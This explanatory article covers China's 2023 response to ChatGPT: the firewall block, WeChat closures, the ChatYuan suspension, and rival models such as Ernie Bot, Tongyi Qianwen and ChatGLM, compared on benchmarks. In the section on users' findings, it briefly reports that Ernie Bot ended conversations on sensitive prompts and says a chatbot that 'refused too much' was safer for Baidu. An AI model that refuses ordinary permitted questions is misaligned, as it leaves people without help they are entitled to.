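# China's response to ChatGPT and the "hundred models war" of early 2023

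## Where did China stand when ChatGPT appeared, and did it ban the chatbot?

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but never officially offered it in China. Within days, Chinese users found ways to access it. Over the following seven months, Chinese platforms and authorities blocked many of these, while Baidu, Alibaba and dozens of other Chinese companies and institutes released rival models in what the Chinese press called the "hundred models war" (百模大战). During the same months, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, drafted rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images and other media.

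China blocked ChatGPT's website, and outside researchers date the block to 2 March 2023. Headlines about a Chinese "ban" had already appeared in February, based on reported orders to companies. Those orders are less certain than the block because the reports relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI itself had excluded Chinese users from the start.

### Chinese models before ChatGPT

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions and write. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

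ChatGPT ran on an updated version of GPT-3. OpenAI had added a further stage of training in which people labelled and rated answers and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. Pandaily's *Tencent's WeChat Restricts ChatGPT Mini Programs* (2022) credited this stage with the chatbot's ability to understand instructions and refuse improper requests. Developers had been able to build on GPT-3 through a programming interface (API) since 2020, but ChatGPT was new in letting anyone with an account type a question on a web page. It had a million users within six days.

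China already had many large models when ChatGPT appeared. The political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 of them in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. Chinese laboratories released these models between 2020 and 2022, some for text and some for images or video. The earliest, from December 2020, had only 2.6 billion parameters, but within a year Chinese developers had built several models larger than GPT-3. The table compares three of the largest text models with GPT-3. It measures training computation in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

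| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training effort (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | about 3,634 |

The last column shows why the models can't be compared by size alone. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but received roughly a fifth of the training, because Huawei's team stopped after 40 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan matched GPT-3 in both size and training about a year and a half later. In 2022 the British laboratory DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that more training data can matter as much as more parameters, and according to Ding and Xiao the race to build larger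 models then slowed.

Some Chinese models were far larger, with trillions of parameters. These were "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for any given piece of text, so their total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation an answer takes. Alibaba trained one with ten trillion parameters in ten days on 512 Nvidia processors.

WuDao 2.0 was the most famous case. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored non-profit laboratory, announced it in the summer of 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that it was a family of separate models for text, images and the two together. The text model came in an 11-billion-parameter version and a 198-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version. No paper clearly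 described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders had little to assess. Differences in how testers phrased their prompts may also have made WuDao 2.0's scores hard to compare with GPT-3's.

Ding and Xiao nevertheless judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind the West. They based this partly on ERNIE 3.0, a much smaller Baidu model whose English version set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Will Duan, the founder of a Shenzhen social app called Proximai, was less impressed. He had been using Baidu's chatbot PLATO, and he told Reuters that ChatGPT was at least a generation more powerful than what China had, though weaker in some respects, such as following the context of a conversation. The two views are compatible, because a record on a set of defined tasks is weak evidence that a model can hold a useful conversation with a stranger.

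Few outsiders could try China's large language models. Ding and Xiao applied for access in January 2023 and counted four Chinese offerings open to outside users: Inspur's Yuan 1.0, BAAI's WuDao platform, the bilingual model GLM-130B, and Baidu's Wenxin platform, which included the ERNIE and PLATO models. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had to state their background and intended use. So China had the research and at least two models trained at GPT-3's scale, but nothing that the public used the way people elsewhere were using ChatGPT.

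### The regulator and its rules

China also had a regulator, the CAC, with rules already in place. The CAC ran a registry where companies filed descriptions of algorithms that can influence public opinion. It had also just prepared the deep synthesis rules, which govern AI-generated media and were usually described in the English-language press as rules on deepfakes. They were signed on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and took effect on 10 January 2023.

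The dates show that the rules were not a reaction to ChatGPT. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, saw them as a sign that the government had anticipated the technology and wanted "to be ahead of the curve". He also expected the great majority of AI-generated content to be non-political. The CAC did not say what the authorities would do about a foreign chatbot that answered political questions freely, and it did not reply when Reuters asked in February.

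### How people in China reached ChatGPT

The first barrier to using ChatGPT in China came from OpenAI, which did not let people in mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia or parts of Africa open accounts. Asked why, the company told Reuters that conditions in certain countries made it "difficult or impossible" to offer the technology in a way consistent with its mission, and that it was working to widen access. OpenAI did not specify those conditions in the reply quoted in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* (Ye, 2023).

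To get past this barrier, users needed a foreign phone number to register and a foreign internet address, which most obtained through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a connection through another country. Enough people managed it for the chatbot to trend on Chinese social media in its first week. Jiang, in *OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy*, described them asking for haikus, emails, computer code and life advice. One user of Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, had it turn a few bullet points into a weekly work report.

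A VPN is also the usual tool for getting round the Great Firewall, China's national system for filtering foreign websites, and this has caused some confusion. The firewall apparently did not block ChatGPT in the first weeks. Ye wrote on 11 February 2023 that Chinese authorities were not blocking OpenAI or ChatGPT.

People without a VPN could go through middlemen. A developer who was abroad or used a proxy could pass questions from a Chinese app to an OpenAI model through OpenAI's API and send back the answers. Dozens of these services appeared on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, as ordinary accounts or as "mini programs", small apps that run inside WeChat. One charged 9.99 yuan, about $1.47, for 20 questions. Other middlemen sold accounts outright. The World of Chinese's *ChatGPT Gold Rush* (2023) found sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu asking between 1 and 10 yuan for an account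 or a single query.

Larger firms also gained access to OpenAI's technology through proxies or existing partnerships with Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. In December, Proximai added a character to its app that used OpenAI's technology to talk. Some of the middlemen did their own censoring. When Reuters asked ChatGPT directly for its thoughts on Xi Jinping, it said it had no personal opinions and set out a range of views, but a WeChat bot given the same question replied that the conversation broke the rules.

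### The closures on WeChat

Tencent acted first, in mid-December 2022, little more than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By Friday 16 December, a search for "ChatGPT" on WeChat no longer returned any mini programs. One of them displayed a notice that its content "did not fall within the scope of the platform's open service", as Deng reported in *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform*. Tencent gave no further explanation. It left up the developers' ordinary WeChat accounts and the tutorials on connecting ChatGPT to the app.

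It is unclear whether this was Tencent's decision or the government's. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'*, drawing on the Japanese newspaper Nihon Keizai, attributed it to a directive from the authorities. Tencent's notice is equally consistent with the company removing unlicensed apps before anyone told it to.

New bots replaced the old ones through January, and the second round of closures came in the third week of February. Feng, in *ChatGPT ban*, checked a number of WeChat accounts on Wednesday 22 February and found that four had stopped offering ChatGPT. Yibai Technology had removed its ChatGPT button, and ChatGPTRobot's mini program had been suspended for "violating relevant laws and regulations". Shenlan BL and AI Duihua had told users over the weekend that the service was unavailable and had pointed them to new accounts, which still worked that Wednesday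 afternoon. The operator of another service that was still running said that regulators had asked them not to speak to the media. That remark is also anonymous, but it comes from someone directly affected and is the closest the coverage gets to a first-hand account of official contact.

CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) reported more closures with similarly vague explanations. Two apps cited violations of unspecified laws, two cited business or policy changes, and Shenlan BL gave only "various reasons". CNN called the cause unclear. Investors reacted, and shares in several Chinese AI companies fell by between 5 and 10 per cent on Thursday 23 February.

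### ChatYuan

Two weeks earlier, a domestic chatbot had gone offline within days of its launch. ChatYuan, developed by a Hangzhou company, opened to the public on 3 February 2023 as one of the first Chinese answers to ChatGPT. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) dates the suspension notice to 9 February, six days after launch, while The Asia Business Daily reports that the service lasted only three days. The six-day account is easier to check because it dates both events.

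The notice said that ChatYuan had violated existing regulations. A later notice cited "system maintenance" and promised that the service would return. Neither mentioned particular answers, but screenshots of some were already circulating. In those published by Taiwan News, ChatYuan called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression, which is not how the Chinese government describes it. It also listed the Chinese economy's problems (weak investment, housing bubbles, pollution) and concluded that the outlook left no room for optimism, but it praised Xi Jinping as "a great leader".

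Chinese social media users assumed that the first two answers had led to ChatYuan's suspension. They may well be right, though the only evidence is the timing and a notice about unnamed rules. It is also unknown whether an official ordered the suspension or the company acted on its own out of fear. ChatYuan was Chinese, so a dislike of American technology cannot explain the suspension. Any chatbot, Chinese or foreign, was a liability in China if its maker could not predict its answers.

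### What the regulators reportedly said

On 22 February 2023, Nikkei Asia published the story that presented scattered closures as a "ban". The Business Post's *Don't offer ChatGPT services* (2023) carried it the same day. The story makes three factual claims, and their sourcing should be read with some care.

- Regulators had instructed Tencent and Ant Group, the financial-technology affiliate of Alibaba, not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. Nikkei attributed this to "people with direct knowledge of the matter".
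- Technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching ChatGPT-like services of their own. This came from the same people.
- Tencent had suspended several third-party services under regulatory pressure, whether they really used ChatGPT or only pretended to. For this Nikkei cited people familiar with the matter.

The story refers only to "regulators" and names no official or document, so it does not establish that the CAC gave the instruction. Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nikkei's questions. Much of the later coverage adds no independent support. ThePrint's *China restrains big tech companies from offering ChatGPT services to public*, for example, is an Indian news agency's retelling of the Nikkei article. On 24 February, Caixin's *China's AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023), a Bloomberg story, did mention reports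 in several Chinese and foreign publications that local apps and websites had been ordered to end ChatGPT access, but noted that some of those reports had since disappeared. Censors may have wanted the subject dropped, or editors may have had doubts.

Nikkei's account is credible in outline. It fits the closures that other reporters verified, and the reporting duty it describes resembles the security assessment that the CAC later proposed in its April draft rules. It also fits what people in the industry said about their own incentives. An executive at one leading company told Nikkei that his firm would not have added ChatGPT even without a warning, because its responses were "uncontrollable" and the platform would be held responsible for them if users asked about politics. But if companies would have avoided ChatGPT anyway, the closures alone cannot prove that anyone ordered them.

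State media were more outspoken than the regulators. On Monday 20 February China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, warned on Weibo that ChatGPT could give "a helping hand to the US government" in spreading disinformation. A state media video that day highlighted the chatbot's answers about Xinjiang, which described mass detention and forced labour of ethnic minorities there. Beijing denies both. Silicon UK's *China Restricts Access To ChatGPT, But Praises AI Potential* quotes a China Daily article which complained that those answers always matched American "political propaganda". China Daily also called for "strict regulations". These pieces show official displeasure, but they were not government orders, and at least two of the WeChat services had already closed over the weekend before they appeared.

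### Was it a ban?

The strongest evidence of state action came out a year and a half later. Chiu (2024), writing for the technology magazine Rest of World, had early access to GFWeb, a system that tracks which websites the Great Firewall blocks. According to its data, the firewall blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023. It also blocked dozens of alternative chatbots and sites built on ChatGPT's technology that month, and Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models, on 7 May.

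*Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) explains how GFWeb works. It sends requests that name a website across the Chinese border, between machines the researchers control on each side. If the name is on a blocklist, the firewall sends both machines forged messages to end the connection, and GFWeb records them. The method needs no volunteers or leaks. Because GFWeb tests hundreds of millions of domains a month, a block may start somewhat before its recorded date. Ye reported that ChatGPT was still unblocked on 11 February, which leaves a window of less than three weeks in which the block could have begun. The Nikkei story appeared within that window.

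*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) also tested the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into a numerical address, by querying some 125,000 servers in China. For ChatGPT, 97 per cent of the answers were false. In Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own internet regimes, only 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of servers blocked the domain. OpenAI refused sign-ups from Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so people in Hong Kong faced only the company's restriction, while people on the mainland also faced Beijing's block.

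The CAC has never had to explain the block, because the firewall's blocklists are not public. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told Rest of World that when sites are blocked in batches, CAC officials have usually made the decision, though this is an informed guess about the ChatGPT case. Open enforcement came later. In mid-2024, the CAC's Chongqing branch ordered a small firm to stop offering ChatGPT through its websites after summoning it. Tech Edition reported that the service had not undergone a safety assessment, so the firm's offence was providing it to the public rather than using ChatGPT.

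People in China kept using ChatGPT privately. In *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023), a story from the news agency AFP that Hong Kong Free Press ran ten days after the block, more than a dozen students described using it for essays and mathematics. One, an eleven-year-old in Shenzhen, said it had halved her study time. People in China were still using VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get access in 2026, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Jeffrey Ding, co-author of the study of Chinese models, described the effect of such blocks as friction. Determined developers get through, he said, but the average person mostly does not bother.

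"Block" is therefore the better word for what China did to ChatGPT itself, and it is accurate from March 2023 on. "Ban" is defensible for what happened to companies that wanted to offer the chatbot to the Chinese public, if one accepts Nikkei's anonymous sources for February. It is misleading if it suggests a published law against ChatGPT or a prohibition aimed at individual users, since neither appears in the reporting of the time. It also leaves out American restrictions on Chinese access, which had worried Chinese researchers well before ChatGPT. In 2021 a BAAI expert, discussing OpenAI's refusal to open GPT-3's interface to China, warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". In February 2023 a technology executive told Nikkei that ChatGPT could never enter China because of censorship and that China would need its own versions.

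## What did Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu release, and how good were the models?

Fudan University's natural language processing laboratory in Shanghai released MOSS on 20 February 2023. It was the next Chinese chatbot to open to the public after ChatYuan, which had been online for a few days. So many people used the site that the server crashed within about a day. TechNode reported that the laboratory then moved it behind an invitation-only waiting list and apologised that MOSS was "still a very immature model".

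MOSS had 16 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. According to Fudan University's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023), the developers attributed its factual errors to this small size and to a lack of conversations with real users. They opened MOSS to the public mainly to collect such conversations. It worked better in English than in Chinese because the underlying model had learned from more than 300 billion English words and only about 30 billion Chinese ones. The team said that an academic laboratory could not match ChatGPT, which left companies to try.

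### Baidu's Ernie Bot

Baidu runs China's largest search engine. In February it announced that it would open a chatbot called Ernie Bot (文心一言) to the public in March and build it into its search engine first. Its shares rose about 15 per cent on the news.

On 9 March, a week before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was still in training and the chatbot still struggled with some basic functions. According to the opening of the story, reproduced in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*, hundreds of people were working around the clock, and other teams had to lend staff and advanced chips that US sanctions no longer let Chinese companies buy. The newspaper also reported that some employees were selling their Baidu shares, according to Semafor. The reporting relied on unnamed sources, but what Baidu showed a week later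 was consistent with it.

Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) reports that he spoke for about half an hour over slides and recordings. In the recordings, the chatbot answered questions about the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, named a company, solved a logic puzzle and made a marketing image and a video. Baidu gave no live demonstration and did not let journalists try the product. Only people with an invitation code could use it. Baidu had some reason for caution, since Google's Bard had made a factual error in its debut in February and Google's parent company had lost about $100 billion in market value.

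Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 per cent while Li was speaking and closed 6.4 per cent down, a loss of around $3 billion in market value. "So far it's all just PowerPoints," one fund manager told Bloomberg. The shares recovered the next day, partly because many Chinese companies wanted the product.

Li's most quoted remark that day exists in two English versions. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as claiming that Ernie Bot "is close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4". ITPro's *Baidu unveils 'Ernie' AI, but can it compete with Western AI rivals?* quotes the event's English interpreter: "Our expectations for Ernie Bot are close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4." The second version, which describes hopes for the product rather than its actual performance, fits better with the rest of the speech. Li admitted that Ernie Bot was not perfect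 and that Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a day or two earlier, so Baidu had almost no time to compare the two models.

Baidu had planned another public event for 27 March, to launch a version for businesses by livestream. That morning it replaced the event with a closed meeting for the first companies testing the product. Baptista reported in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* that Baidu said more than 120,000 companies had applied and it wanted to serve them first. Journalists received more recordings, this time of Ernie Bot summarising financial statements and making slides. The shares fell by up to 4.5 per cent. The number of applicants was Baidu's best evidence of success, but it measured curiosity about the product rather than its quality. The 600 or more organisations that had signed up by Ernie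 Bot's launch included a temple in Zhengzhou, and none of them could have tested the finished product.

Baidu disclosed little about how it had built Ernie Bot. Li said it had more than 100 billion parameters and admitted that it was weaker in English than in Chinese. It came from a line of Ernie models that Baidu had been releasing since 2019. The 2021 paper *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* shows an earlier model in that line beating Inspur's Yuan 1.0 on nine Chinese tasks, such as classifying news stories. Some Chinese commentators doubted that Baidu could add conversational skill in a few weeks.

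In *Countdown to ERNIE*, Zhang (2023) translated several of these commentators. One of them, a popular technology blogger, pointed out that Baidu's image generator had drawn an American flag behind "a patriotic cat". Baidu responded by banning the word "patriotic" and related words from prompts. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* reported that Ernie Bot seemed to translate image requests into English before drawing. If the older generator did the same, or had learned from English captions, that would explain the flag. Good Chinese training text was scarce. English accounted for about 60 per cent of the content on the ten million top-ranked websites and Chinese for 1.4 per cent, and much of what people wrote in Chinese was in apps that outsiders could not search.

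### Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen

Alibaba announced its chatbot three weeks after Baidu, and with less ceremony. On 7 April, its cloud division introduced Tongyi Qianwen (通义千问) on its WeChat account and invited corporate clients to test it. Jiang reports in *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services* that the website was sparse and gave no details of what the service could do. The terms of use linked the service to Damo Academy, Alibaba's research arm, which had presented an earlier large model in September 2022.

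The full announcement followed on 11 April, the day the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI. Alibaba Cloud (2023) said that it would put the model into all of the group's products, beginning with two:

- DingTalk, its workplace app, where the model would summarise meetings, write emails and turn a photograph of a handwritten idea into a small working app
- Tmall Genie, its smart speaker, where it would tell children stories and suggest recipes

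Alibaba also planned to sell the model through its cloud. A client could train Tongyi Qianwen further on its own documents to get a model for its own business, without paying for the expensive first stage of training. Developers could apply to test an API. In the same announcement, Alibaba cut the price of some cloud servers by up to 40 per cent and of some storage by up to 70 per cent.

The plan made commercial sense for Alibaba, which rents out computers, because every customer who adapted or ran the model would pay for computing time. Tongyi Qianwen could therefore earn money without being the best chatbot in China. The announcement gave no parameter count or test scores, so outsiders had even less to judge it by than for Ernie Bot.

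### Zhipu's ChatGLM

Zhipu AI, a much smaller company that developed its models with Tsinghua University, published far more. Its chatbot, an adapted version of the bilingual model GLM-130B, went online on 14 March 2023, two days before Li's presentation.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 130 billion parameters, trained between 6 May and 3 July 2022 on 768 Nvidia A100 processors. The model learned from 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. Its training took about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, nearly the same as GPT-3's, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. More than 30 preliminary runs failed, and the team spent months learning to prevent sudden jumps in the model's error. GLM-130B did about as well as GPT-3 or better on a broad set of English tests, and it clearly beat Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which was twice its size,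 on Chinese ones.

GLM stands for General Language Model, a training method that Du, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *GLM*, had proposed. Where GPT models learn by predicting the next token, GLM models learn by filling in blanks:

1. Pick short stretches of a text at random, about three tokens long on average, until they cover some 15 per cent of it.
2. Replace each stretch with a single blank. "The company released the model in March" might become "The company ___ model in ___". The blank does not show how many words are missing.
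3. Shuffle the missing stretches into a random order.
4. Have the model fill the blanks one at a time, token by token, and decide for itself where each stretch ends. It can see the text on both sides of a blank and everything it has already filled in.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the original words become more probable, and repeat with new text.

Seeing the text on both sides of a gap should help a model understand a passage, but a chatbot has to write text with nothing after it. So 70 per cent of GLM-130B's training sequences had one long blank at the end, which the model filled by continuing the text, as GPT does. The other 30 per cent had short blanks.

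GLM-130B could continue a text but had not been trained to hold a conversation. Zeng, Xu and colleagues recount in *ChatGLM* (2024) that ChatGPT prompted Zhipu to add that training. The developers wrote example questions and answers, mostly without outside annotators, and trained the model to imitate them. The resulting model, ChatGLM-130B, went online in March.

On the same day Zhipu released a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. It attracted far more attention than the company expected. The model had 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, or roughly 160 per parameter, compared with three for GLM-130B. This followed the lesson of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The release page, *ChatGLM-6B*, lists training on human ratings of answers among its methods, as OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Zhipu's 2024 history claims less, and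 credits mostly the imitation of written examples.

People could run ChatGLM-6B at home because of its size in memory. Computers usually store a model's parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. For ChatGLM-6B that makes

6.2 billion × 2 bytes = 12.4 gigabytes.

This fits on an expensive gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 3090, which has 24 gigabytes, but not on an RTX 2080 Ti, which has 11. Zhipu also offered the model at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

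6.2 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.1 gigabytes.

Zhipu put the practical minimum at 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, because the card has to hold the conversation and intermediate results as well as the model. Many ordinary gaming computers had that much.

Using 4 bits per parameter saves memory but reduces precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 steps and keeps a scaling factor to stretch those steps over the right range. This rounding had little effect on GLM-130B, whose score fell by 0.74 per cent on one language test and rose by 0.05 per cent on another. At 4 bits, even that larger model ran on four RTX 3090s. A Chinese student or small company could therefore work on ChatGLM-6B without an invitation, a foreign phone number or a data centre. Neither Baidu nor Alibaba offered such access that spring.

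### What users and journalists found

Baptista reported that when Reuters tested Ernie Bot in late March, the chatbot had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions. The Washington Post also gained access and found that a sensitive prompt ended the conversation, leaving only a button to start a new one. After what had happened to ChatYuan, it was safer for Baidu to release a chatbot that refused too much.

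Early users were more positive than investors. The China Project described a detailed review on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, which found Ernie Bot fast, able to remember earlier parts of a conversation and perhaps better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. The reviewer still gave it 65 out of 100, compared with 90 for GPT-4, partly because its prose was clumsy and its programming weak. These scores were one person's opinion, but they were based on using the product rather than watching a recording.

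### The C-Eval test

In May 2023 researchers in Shanghai, Beijing and Edinburgh published a more systematic comparison, *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023). It uses 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 subjects, from middle-school history to the qualifying exams for doctors and accountants. The researchers took most questions from mock exams and small local exams, often stored as PDF or Word files, because these were less likely than the national exams to be in the models' training data. They also kept the answers to the main test set private. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

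The table gives the share of correct answers. "With examples" means the prompt began with five sample questions and their answers. The eight hard subjects are in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The middle column comes from a later version of the paper, which left out the model from the start-up MiniMax.

| Model | Developer | All subjects, with examples | All subjects, no examples | Hard subjects, with examples |
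|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 68.7 | 66.4 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 54.4 | 51.0 | 41.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | 49.0 | – | 27.3 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | 40.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | 34.5 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| MOSS | Fudan University | 31.1 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Guessing | | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Baidu and its supporters had argued before the launch that a model built for Chinese would have a natural advantage in China. These results showed a narrow one. MiniMax beat ChatGPT in the humanities, by 70.1 to 62.8 per cent in modern Chinese history and by 73.5 to 60.7 in Mao Zedong Thought. In science and engineering it trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points, and on the hard subjects it did barely better than guessing. ChatGPT, though trained mostly on English, still did better on the Chinese exam as a whole. Knowledge of China came from Chinese text, but the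 ability to reason through a physics problem apparently carried over between languages.

Smaller models did even worse. Huang and colleagues used the smaller models' scores to dispute the then-popular claim that a chatbot with around ten billion parameters could match ChatGPT. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, a test from April 2023, found a similar gap. MOSS got less than 26 per cent right across the test's four domains and placed second to last, while a version of GPT-3.5 averaged 41.3 per cent.

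However, C-Eval, the best-known Chinese test of that spring, did not cover the main chatbot of any of the three companies. In the later version, Huang and colleagues explained that they had no authorisation to test Ernie Bot or Tongyi Qianwen and publish the results. They tested GLM-130B but not ChatGLM-130B, the chatbot Zhipu had made from it. Political filtering also limited their testing of MiniMax's model. Its API withdrew any answer that mentioned politicians or wars, so the researchers could complete one part of their experiment only for science subjects.

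A small model's score could also depend heavily on how testers asked the questions and read the answers. In their 2024 history, Zeng and colleagues gave ChatGLM-6B only 23.7 per cent on C-Eval, less than guessing would score and far below the 38.9 in the table. They gave its successor, ChatGLM2-6B, 51.7 per cent in June 2023, about level with ChatGPT. The successor had more and better training data, but it still solved only 26 per cent of a set of primary-school mathematics problems, so it had not caught up with ChatGPT overall in three months.

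### Was the gap two months?

By early April Li was saying that Ernie Bot was "maybe two months at most" behind ChatGPT. The gap between their release dates was wider, as Ernie Bot came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and then only for invited users. The general public in China did not get access until the end of August.

A fairer reading is that Ernie Bot would need two more months to become as good as ChatGPT was. Nobody published a test in the spring of 2023 that could show whether this was true. The Chinese models that Huang and colleagues could measure in mid-May, two months after Baidu's launch, had not caught up with ChatGPT. The best was 5.4 points behind it overall and 14 points behind on the hard subjects. It was almost 20 points behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in the same week as Ernie Bot.

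The first broad exam results for Ernie Bot itself came from *E-EVAL* (2024), a test built from Chinese school subjects. Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat came first of 15 models with 88.8 per cent. Ernie Bot and its successor, Ernie Bot 4.0, both ranked above GPT-4, which came fifth, and ChatGPT, which came eleventh. School exams in Chinese favour models trained on a lot of Chinese text, and by then Baidu had had most of a year to improve its product. The results make it plausible that Baidu caught up with ChatGPT on such questions during 2023, but they can't show that it did so by June. Li's two-month estimate for ChatGPT was promotional, and it was much too short for GPT-4.

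## Why did so many models appear at once, and how many mattered?

By the summer of 2023, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu had dozens of competitors in the "hundred models war". Colville's *Hundred Model War* traces one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a March 2023 episode of the podcast OneMoreAI, in which an unnamed entrepreneur predicted that a few strong models would survive the competition. The Chinese phrase, 百模大战, differs by one character from 百团大战, the name of the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a 1940 Communist campaign against the Japanese army.

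The phrase "hundred models war" had reached the headlines by 3 July, when 郜 (2023), in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来*, likened the rush to the "thousand groups war" between group-buying websites in the early years of the mobile internet. The state news agency Xinhua and the People's Daily used the phrase often. In September, a senior Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models", BusinessWorld reported. The state broadcaster CCTV put the phrase on its list of the year's top ten buzzwords.

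The other main entrants came from several industries:

- **February:** Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced that he was investing $50 million of his own money in a ChatGPT-like application. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* reports that his company, Light Year, also bought OneFlow, an AI software start-up.
- **10 April:** SenseTime, a computer-vision company, presented its SenseNova models and a chatbot called SenseChat, though Yang and He (2023), in *Latest in Chinese AI*, date the event to 11 April.
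- **April:** Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan.
- **By early May:** Huawei, the security-software company 360 and the games company Kunlun had joined, according to TMTPost's *Besieging ChatGPT*.
- **6 May:** iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, launched its Spark model.
- **7 June:** The Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternLM on the first day of the national university entrance exam.

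### Why so many could try

Many Chinese developers were already building large language models before the rush of early 2023. CCID Consulting counted some 130 that Chinese companies, universities and institutes launched between 2019 and July 2023, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023). Sixty-four came out in the first seven months of 2023, so about half were older. One earlier model, which a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute built with Huawei to handle three kinds of data, won the top prize at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2022. Such teams learned from ChatGPT which product the public wanted.

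Chinese developers also had an unusually open home market, because neither OpenAI nor the Chinese authorities let ChatGPT compete there. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* counts the absence of leading Western rivals among the reasons for the industry's progress. This protected public chatbots more than business software. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024) found as late as June 2024 that most Chinese firms exploring generative AI relied on OpenAI's programming interface, Google's Gemini or open models such as Meta's.

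Investors rewarded companies for joining the rush. Jiemian News' *Is the age of Large Language Models just arrived* reported that Kunlun's shares rose by more than 80 per cent in the weeks after the start of March, although the company said its AI products had brought in no revenue. DeepLang, a start-up from Tsinghua University whose products included a reverse dictionary, reached a valuation of about $100 million in April. Five months after its founding, Baichuan was about to close a funding round that would value it at $1 billion. US dollar funds were becoming more cautious about early-stage Chinese companies, but domestic investors largely made up for them in 2023. Some managers also feared standing aside. Colville quotes an unnamed entrepreneur who described the reasoning as "if I don't do it, it will look like I'm not very active".

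Cloud companies could earn money even from other developers' models. By September 2023, Baidu and Alibaba were renting out access to Meta's Llama 2 alongside their own models, according to The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. Alibaba also invested billions of dollars in at least five leading start-ups, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Training models takes a lot of computing power, so such start-ups were potential cloud customers. Income arrived slowly, though, and in the last quarter of 2023 Baidu attributed 656 million yuan, about 8 per cent, of its cloud division's 8.4 billion yuan in revenue to generative AI.

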